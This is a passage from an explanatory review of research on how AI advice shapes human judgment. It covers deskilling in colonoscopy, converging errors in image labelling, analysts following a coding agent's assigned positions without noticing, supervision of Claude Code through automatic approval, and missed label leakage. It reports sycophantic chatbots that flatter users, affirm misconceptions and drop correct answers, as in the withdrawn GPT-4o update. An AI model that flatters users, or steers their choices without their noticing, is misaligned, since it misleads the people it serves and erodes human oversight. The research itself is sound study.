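Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, but they did not measure any of these. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

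The main evidence that doctors search differently with AI comes from an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. According to a letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov, doctors' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance during inspection when the AI was on, and the doctors more often mistook normal lining for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors wait for the AI's marks when they should be searching systematically.

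This is evidence that doctors become complacent while the AI is running, but not yet that they keep searching less when it is off. With the AI off, the Polish doctors could see that no marks were coming. A shorter gaze path may also be harmless if the marks direct the eye straight to the right place. In Norway, both groups of endoscopists took longer to withdraw the camera with the AI on, so they were not using it to finish sooner.

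Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more benign account, which they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The researchers argue that this becomes dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. If reallocation were happening in Poland, better exposure of the lining should have helped doctors find more with the AI on than they did before it arrived, but they found no more.

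## Image-labelling experiments in which judgments converge

AI advice can make people's judgments more alike without anyone losing a skill, and each person may become more accurate. But people adopt the AI's errors along with its right answers, and those who share an error cannot correct each other. Image-labelling experiments are well suited to measuring this because researchers know the right answers and can give hundreds of people the same pictures.

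### What people knew and the AI did not

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied *unique human knowledge*, meaning what people know that an AI does not. A person needs this knowledge to catch the AI's errors. (The Borgs of the title are cyborgs from Star Trek that perform well but have no individuality.)

*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019), an earlier paper from the same team, shows roughly how much people know that the AI doesn't. Online workers assigned each of 100 photographs to one of ten classes. For a photograph of a dog, the options might include poodle, boxer and Siberian husky. People working alone were right 72% of the time, and an image classifier from Google was right 77% of the time. When the researchers paired people with the classifier through confidence-based routing, with a threshold of 0.717, the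 pairs averaged 87%. Since this was ten points better than the classifier alone, the average person must have been right on at least ten of the 23 photographs that the classifier got wrong.

People made poor use of this knowledge when they decided which photographs to delegate. Another group, who could hand any photograph to the classifier, scored 74%, not significantly better than people working alone. They handed over more of the easier photographs as difficulty rose, but their choices among the hard ones had no clear relation to difficulty, because many of those looked easy to them. Alok Gupta, one of the researchers, calls this a lack of "metaknowledge" in a lecture described in Purdue University's *Beware the Borgs* (2025).

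### Better individuals and worse groups

The 2021 study used the same kind of task to test advice. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) reuses its data and describes the design. Of 458 people, 146 worked without help, 160 saw the classifier's suggested class, and 152 saw both the suggestion and the classifier's certainty. The classifier was again right on 77 of the 100 photographs.

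Advice made individuals more accurate, but their answers converged and their unique knowledge shrank. Fügener and colleagues then used the experimental data to simulate groups, and those with AI advice were far less effective than those without it. Participants had replaced some of their own right answers with the classifier's wrong ones. Loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the session took about an hour.

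Advice can help individuals while hurting groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people without advice correctly label 75% of the photographs the classifier gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The classifier's advice raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 40%. Eleven people then vote on each photograph, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

| | One person's accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of eleven |
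|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 72% | 92% |
| With advice | 79% | 83% |

A majority vote amplifies individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. On the 23 photographs the classifier mislabelled, the majority of eleven people who are each right 60% of the time is right about 75% of the time. When advice lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. On the other 77 photographs, the group was already right about 97% of the time, so advice could improve its accuracy only slightly.

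Showing people the classifier's certainty did little to preserve unique knowledge. They accepted fewer of its suggestions, including correct ones. Personalised advice, which adapts to how each person makes decisions, worked well for individuals and for groups of every size in the study. This may be because people who receive different advice are less likely to make the same mistake.

Members of the simulated groups did not talk to each other. Discussion might let someone who recognises the dog persuade the rest, but the confidence ratings give some reason to doubt this. Taudien and colleagues found that, on a four-point scale, suggestions raised people's certainty by 0.26 points when their final answer was wrong and by only 0.11 when it was right. A person who has adopted the classifier's mistake may therefore argue for it more confidently. Displaying the classifier's certainty removed the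 increase on wrong answers, so it helped people judge when they might be wrong, though it did little for unique knowledge.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Averaging works because mistakes in different directions cancel out. Suppose that *n* people estimate a number. Each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n*σ² from the individuals plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of their average:

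σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as more people join, but the first does not, so the variance of the group's average can't fall below ρσ², however large the group. The table shows the effect for ten people.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Error variance of the average of ten | Number of independent people with the same error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.19σ² | 5.3 |
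| 0.3 | 0.37σ² | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.64σ² | 1.6 |

When ten reviewers work separately and agree, their agreement is strong evidence, because separate mistakes would rarely lead to the same wrong answer. If all ten start from the same AI output, they may all accept it even when it is wrong. In the earlier insurance example, a claim approved by ten clerks who fully defer would be 90% likely to be right, the same as a claim approved by one. A manager who counts their approvals as ten independent opinions is making an error called correlation neglect.

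Advice can raise the correlation between people's errors enough to make the group's average less accurate, even though each person's estimate improves. Suppose that ten people and an AI all make independent errors with a variance of 1. Without advice, the average of the ten people's estimates has an error variance of 0.10. If each person then averages their own estimate with the AI's, the variance of each person's error falls to 0.5. But every estimate now includes the AI's error, so the correlation between people's errors rises from 0 to 0.5, and the error variance of the group's average rises to 0.275.

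In this example, advice would still improve the judgment of two people, make no difference to three and worsen that of any larger group. Taudien and colleagues similarly summarise the image experiment as showing that advice helped individuals but not larger groups. The AI's information is still useful if the group counts it once. Adding its estimate as an eleventh opinion would lower the variance to about 0.09.

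Consulting several AIs may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three 2024 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. The contrast probably exaggerates the difference, because part of the error in any forecast of a yes-or-no event comes from the outcome itself, which all forecasters share. Two independent forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

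The formula also leaves out *bias*, an average error in one direction. If everyone's estimates are 5 points too high on average, the group's estimate will be too, however many people it includes. All three of Spiro's models were biased toward "yes", giving it too high a probability.

### A bias that passes from people to an AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias as it passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers then chose "more sad" for 65.3% of 300 new sets.

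In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also shifted, from "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

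For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, who saw the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets themselves. Another 50 people then worked with these judgments in the same way as others had worked with the network's.

| Share of "more sad" answers (the right share is 50%) | With the network | People only |
|---|---|---|
| First group, judging alone | 53.1% | 53.1% |
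| Network or second group, after learning from those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, judging alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same people's initial answers while working with a partner | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The bias did not grow significantly at any step in the chain of people. One reason is that the second group was only slightly biased, so the last group had little bias to learn.

The network amplified the bias because the first group's answers were unreliable. They were right only 63% of the time, so the network could not predict them well from the faces alone and did better by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "more sad", the network reproduced a 3-point bias. When the labels were random with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time.

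The network was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people it had learned from, so it was reasonable for its users to take notice of it. But its overall figures imply that it was right on about 81% of the sad sets and only about 51% of the happy ones, which is about chance level.

Participants' beliefs about their partner also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was another person, the share of "more sad" answers still rose, but only from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. When they presented human answers as an AI's, the share rose from 49.0% to 54.6%.

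The influence in this loop is mutual because the AI learned its bias from people and then biased its users. In the mammogram experiments, influence went only one way, from the AI's wrong suggestions to the readers. After a loop like this one, people and the AI agree more often that a face is sad, and people are less able to notice that the AI labels too many faces sad. A company that trains its AI on reviewers' judgments and then shows those reviewers the AI's output has built the same kind of loop.

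The experiment followed only one round of this feedback loop, though. The people who became biased were not the ones who had labelled the faces, and Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the biased group's answers. The abstract describes a "snowball effect", but how far errors would grow over further rounds can still only be inferred.

### An accurate AI improved people's judgment

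In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, another overestimated by 25 points on average, and the third made random errors as large on average as the second's. On each trial, people gave their own estimate before they saw the program's.

With the accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 points when working alone to 13.5. With the biased program, their tendency to overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. The random errors had no significant effect on bias or accuracy. People may pick up consistent errors more readily than random ones because they can learn the pattern. In follow-up experiments, 50 people worked with only the accurate program and another 50 with only the biased one. The first group's improvement and the second group's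 bias both grew over five blocks.

Answering first did not prevent this, although it may have discouraged deference among clinicians in some of the earlier studies. It stops people from copying the AI's answer to the case in front of them, but they can still learn its tendencies from previous cases, and may not realise that they have. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

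Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. After viewing these images, people asked to pick the likely financial manager from six faces chose a White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

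### Convergence with language models

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) cites earlier work that found language models tend to give more uniform answers than groups of people do. It also cites experiments in fiction writing and product design where AI made individuals' work more creative but the work as a whole less varied. In an extreme case reported in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), all of the toy ideas people produced without AI were unique, compared with 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT.

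The same review describes convergence outside the laboratory with other kinds of AI. Among 52,000 chess players, feedback from AI analysis improved individual play, but players converged on similar openings. Scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers, but AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Neither finding shows shared error, because the chess players may have converged on openings that really are better, and a narrower range of topics does not make any paper wrong. But a field that explores less is less likely to discover what its tools have missed.

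Evidence from everyday use of language models is mixed. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of real-world GPT use that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out, but increases in some periods.

Spiro looked for convergence among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict events, and found none. Spiro compared the community's forecasts on 179 questions before November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and after 1 February 2023. Forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but they also moved towards what happened. Once Spiro accounted for the outcomes, the models' remaining influence was indistinguishable from zero. The forecasts did not become less spread out either.

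This is weak evidence against convergence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it measured the second set of forecasts soon after the launch. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

Handing decisions to an AI can make them more varied in some respects. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a generic AI agent's choices for people were much less distinctive than people's own choices, but more diverse in topic. Personalised agents did not increase topic diversity, and they reduced diversity on a psychological measure. This suggests that although personalisation preserved variety in Fügener and colleagues' image task, it may not do so in every task.

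Convergence can also mean that people are learning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decision tasks such as allocating investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot tended to side with them, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push participants further apart.

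On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when it stated more facts and gave more arguments against the person's initial leaning, so people seem to have drawn useful information from it. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people's choices, which can narrow because people move towards the truth or because they pick up the same mistake. To tell which is happening in a workplace, an employer would have to check whether reviewers still disagreed about the cases the AI got wrong.

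## Analysts working with a coding agent

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answers and could count how many of the AI's errors people caught. Expert work also involves choices that have no single right answer, such as how to define productivity. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested who really makes such choices when a professional works with a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs programs. A coin flip determined which side the agent took, and the analysts in the trial usually took the same side.

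### Four choices with two good answers

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service. The researchers who ran the study also belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, about 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service. The board would expand it if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4%, but had not defined productivity.

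*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options the analysts faced. The figures below are invented to show why each choice matters.

- The outcome could be crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Advice to buy more fertiliser might raise the first and lower the second. A cooperative short of land would care more about the first, and one short of cash about the second.
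- The comparison could use *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the other farms' improvement over time from the enrolled farms' improvement. This removes lasting differences between the groups, such as better soil, but assumes that both would otherwise have improved equally. The alternative, *levels adjustment*, compares the farms' productivity directly and corrects for recorded differences such as size, but misses anything nobody recorded. If enrolled farms improved by 8% and the others by 5%, the first method gives an effect of 3 points. If enrolled farms now produce 5% more than similar farms outside the programme, the second gives 5%.
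- The estimate could cover only enrolled farms or the full membership. Enrolled farms show whether the service worked for its users, while the full membership shows what a general rollout might achieve. If the service raises productivity by 6% on the 40% of farms that enrolled and would raise it by 2% on the rest, the average for all members is 3.6%.
- The average could count every farm equally or weight farms by production. Suppose that 90 small farms gain 5%, while ten large farms that grow half the crop gain 1%. The average farm gains 4.6%, but the cooperative's total output rises by only 3%.

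Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, so the same data could support either expanding the service or closing it.

For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, explains that the agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

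### What the coin flips changed

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so an analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the agent's position determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts' own inclinations determined the other 28%, and half of those happened to match the agent's position.

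The table gives the four effects that Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered for testing.

| What the agent's side affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether analysts switched after taking a side | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | +17 | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that their own estimate did not support | +23 | 0.110 |

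Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed (60% minus the 53-point effect). The agent could therefore overturn an opinion as well as supply one. But on 77% of the choices, it stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, so the switching figure probably rests on a small number of choices. On 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

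The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation is uncertain because each analyst made only one recommendation, which gave less data than the analytical choices did. The agent also appears to have affected recommendations indirectly, through the estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service knowing only which side the agent had taken on the four analytical choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The analysis was not planned in advance and the sample was small, so the 82% may be somewhat too high, but an agent could plausibly change a recommendation without mentioning it, by influencing how the analyst measures productivity.

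### Influence where no answer is right

Overreliance and the catch rate are both undefined for these choices because neither option was wrong, so there were no errors to follow or catch. Agreement is not a fault in itself, since an analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses no accuracy by using the one the agent suggests.

Researchers can measure an agent's influence by randomly assigning which option it favours and comparing the choices people make. Agreement alone doesn't show influence, because if an analyst and an agent both choose yield per hectare, each might have chosen it without the other. Researchers can also measure how often people abandon a position when the agent disagrees, and whether their later explanations reveal what influenced them.

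A single workplace report involves no coin flips, but a reviewer could still run all 16 analyses and count how many clear the board's threshold. If only some do, the recommendation depends on judgment calls that the analyst should be able to defend. Turner similarly proposes that anyone who signs an analysis should be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives.

A board that hires an expert presumably wants the expert's judgment on questions like these, so the agent's influence can matter even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. It matters more if many analysts use the same agent. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who followed it would mostly submit the same analysis, and their agreement would add little evidence, as with the shared errors in image labelling. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*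 (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the researchers warned of such a false consensus, including among teams that review the safety of AI systems.

However, agents do not always converge. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and asked each to test the same six hypotheses without human help. The agents differed substantially in the measures they chose, and so in their results. Apparently, a single model nearly always prefers the same option on some questions but not on others.

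### Whether the analysts noticed

When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the other analysts.

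Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called this a classic case of subconscious manipulation, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The agent made its arguments openly, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and people who find an argument convincing often repeat it without saying where they heard it. Their failure to mention the agent is therefore weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along.

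Either way, managers face the same practical problem, because the written justifications looked like independent reasoning and rarely showed the agent's part in them. According to IT之家, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The agent may have made the analyses technically better. IT之家 reports serious methodological or coding flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

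The comparison group was 11 people who chose not to use the agent, so the percentages correspond to about 3 flawed analyses out of 50 and 6 out of 11. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups may have differed in skill, motivation or familiarity with current tools. The coin flips don't correct for those differences, because they determined which side the agent took, not who used it.

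Even if the agent does prevent coding errors, it can still decide what the analysis measures. An employer who counted only errors would see a clear improvement, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would have no reason to question a choice between two defensible methods.

### How far the trial's results apply

The agent was instructed to favour one option, which probably increased its influence. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and an agent without such instructions might do so more often. The 91% figure shows that an uninstructed agent still favours some options, but not how strongly it would argue for them.

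The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts had all passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. People who know a field well may have firmer views about what to measure. Analysts might also think harder if a real cooperative's money were at stake.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration keeps researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, and late registration protects against this less well. Choosing an analysis this way could hardly produce an effect of 72 points, but it could much more easily shift the effect on the recommendation, which has a p-value of 0.069.

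The trial's most important limitation for any claim about drift is that each analyst took part in only one session. It shows strong deference from the start but cannot show whether that deference grows. Anthropic's economic researchers put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so regular users have far more time to learn where its judgment is good, or to stop questioning it.

### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

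Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records to see how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they gained experience with it. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, such as running a command or changing a file. They could instead turn on automatic approval and let the agent work until they stopped it.

New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. On its own, this looks like the decline in monitoring that research on complacency predicts. But Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work that the agent does in response to one message.)

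The two changes make sense together. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, but users who let the agent run have to interrupt to correct it. Experienced users may therefore be replacing step-by-step approval with watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic treats the ability to intervene when it matters, rather than approval of each action, as the main requirement of oversight.

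Users may still be neglecting to check the agent's work, since the records do not show how many of its mistakes they caught. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often, so they could interrupt more and still catch a smaller share of its errors. The technology site The Decoder stressed that the rise in interventions was modest compared with the freedom users granted. Users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

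The comparison by experience has two other weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually committed, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate changes in their behaviour from changes in who is still using the agent.

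Approving every action is a poor benchmark for good supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests.

That figure alone does not prove inattention, since most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer and one who refused 3% at random would both approve 97%. Anthropic reports that auto mode, which lets the agent proceed without most of these requests, did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. From then on, a high rate of automatic approval is weaker evidence of users' trust, because many will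 have kept the default.

Some supervision has moved from individual actions to the plan behind them. In *Trustworthy agents*, Anthropic describes a mode in which Claude Code presents its intended steps and the user edits or approves them before work begins. The company found that users most want to exercise judgment at the level of the plan. Reviewing the plan spares them dozens of tedious approvals, but a plan for a data analysis contains the kind of choices on which the analysts studied by Herdagdelen and colleagues followed the agent. A user who approves a plan without considering the alternatives has not really reviewed it.

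### Twenty professionals and a missing label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent on a task where it tended to make a specific, hidden error. They asked the participants to think aloud as they worked. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, a task from a real hiring assessment that normally allowed several days.

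As stated in the instructions, the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute label. Without human guidance, the agent tended to build this label from the same variables it then used to predict it, an error called *label leakage*. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave and then "predict" departures from working hours. The model's measured accuracy is above 90%, but it has only recovered the rule used to create the label.

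Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of the 11 people responsible noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem.

This is much worse than the 6% rate of serious flaws among Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts, who had passed a test in the relevant methods, had about twice as much time and used a newer model. Ma and colleagues also chose a task on which they knew the agent would fail, much as the mammogram researchers planted wrong suggestions, so their result shows how analysts miss such an error, not how often agents make one.

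Two researchers rated each session from 1, where the agent worked autonomously, to 5, where the person was fully involved. People who were more involved tended to finish less of the work (rank correlation −0.59) but understand it better (0.73). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but could not explain how their models worked or say that the label was missing. One data scientist understood everything but finished an eighth of the required work.

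Ma and colleagues also say that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who left the implementation to the agent averaged 52% for validity, and those who steered it averaged 62%. Involvement correlated significantly with completeness and understanding but not with validity. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants also had only half an hour, so they had to choose between finishing and understanding, and a longer deadline might have allowed both.

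Eight participants counted as experts, based on their self-rated experience with data science. They broke the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and directed its methods more often than the novices did. On average, they scored 51% on questions about their own work, compared with 22% for the novices. But three of the eight scored zero, including one who had handed the task to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Of the six experts who trained a model, four had label leakage, compared with seven of nine novices.

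People were poor judges of their own involvement, which is another reason to doubt self-reports like those in the coin-flip trial. Seven of the 12 novices said they kept more control over an agent than the researchers observed, and none said they kept less. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their notebooks were no better.

Some participants asked agents to do the checking. One had several agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether its notebook met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but both had label leakage. Checking against a list of required outputs does not test whether the label makes sense, and an agent may well overlook its own error when it reviews its work.

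*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also concludes that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding, based on a study in which people wrote code with AI help and later extended it. Poor understanding could make the next error harder to catch, even for someone trying to check.

Deference to an agent does not explain all the missed errors, because participants also missed some when Ma and colleagues asked them to review a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without any AI. Most people caught errors that were visible in the text, and 70% noticed that an analysis had wrongly excluded people who did not use the tool under study. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, none of the 20 participants noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations were practically zero,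 such as −0.005.

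## Chatbots that agree with the people who consult them

The coding agent in the coin-flip trial argued for its assigned side whatever the analyst thought. Chatbots more often lean towards what the user already thinks, and this sycophancy stops them from correcting the user.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots on human approval in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
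2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate any answer.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 56% of the time. The reward model learns to score it slightly higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer every time, so it may end up agreeing with users in far more than 56% of cases, much as the network trained on face judgments exaggerated a small bias in its labels.

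*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. The paper also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, on common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time.

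The five chatbots in that study, all now obsolete, praised a text more if the user claimed to have written it and often gave up right answers when challenged. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. But approval was not the only cause, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic before the third step of training began, and that step increased only some forms of sycophancy.

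More recent evidence suggests that raters only weakly prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three sets of human comparisons. In the set that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a set with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, but when users of a public voting site made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points.

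Developers also use AI models as raters, which can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and the effect of 20 random values had no consistent direction. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can arise, but not how often.

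### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known public example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

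OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company released it. Users' approval had probably helped cause the problem, so asking whether users liked the model was a poor way to detect it.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

Agreement is sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. *FIGS* (2026) describes a newer test and criticises an earlier one for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the user gave the chatbot a good reason to change it.

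Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on which conversations are studied. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against the chatbot's view and 9% when they did not.

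Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found much higher rates, from 30% to 73% across five models. (A different Jain led the fact-checking study.) They adapted ten stories from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that did not suggest the writer was at fault. The two results are compatible because many of the people in Anthropic's sample may have been right.

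### Three weeks of personal advice

People who consult an agreeable chatbot may become less inclined to ask others who would disagree with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with 1,364 American adults over three weeks. They randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- a sycophantic chatbot that supported their views
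- a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides
- a challenging one that questioned their views
- no chatbot

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters in which they had done or might do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

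| Outcome | Sycophantic against neutral | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| How much more inclined people were to ask friends and family than the AI for advice | 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood people felt by others than by the AI | 0.13 against 0.56 points | 0.25 |
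| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These effects are small. The shift in where people would turn for advice appeared early and lasted through the third week.

Ibrahim and colleagues also estimated how much of that shift came about through changes in how people felt. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not explain the shift, and people who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not the feelings.

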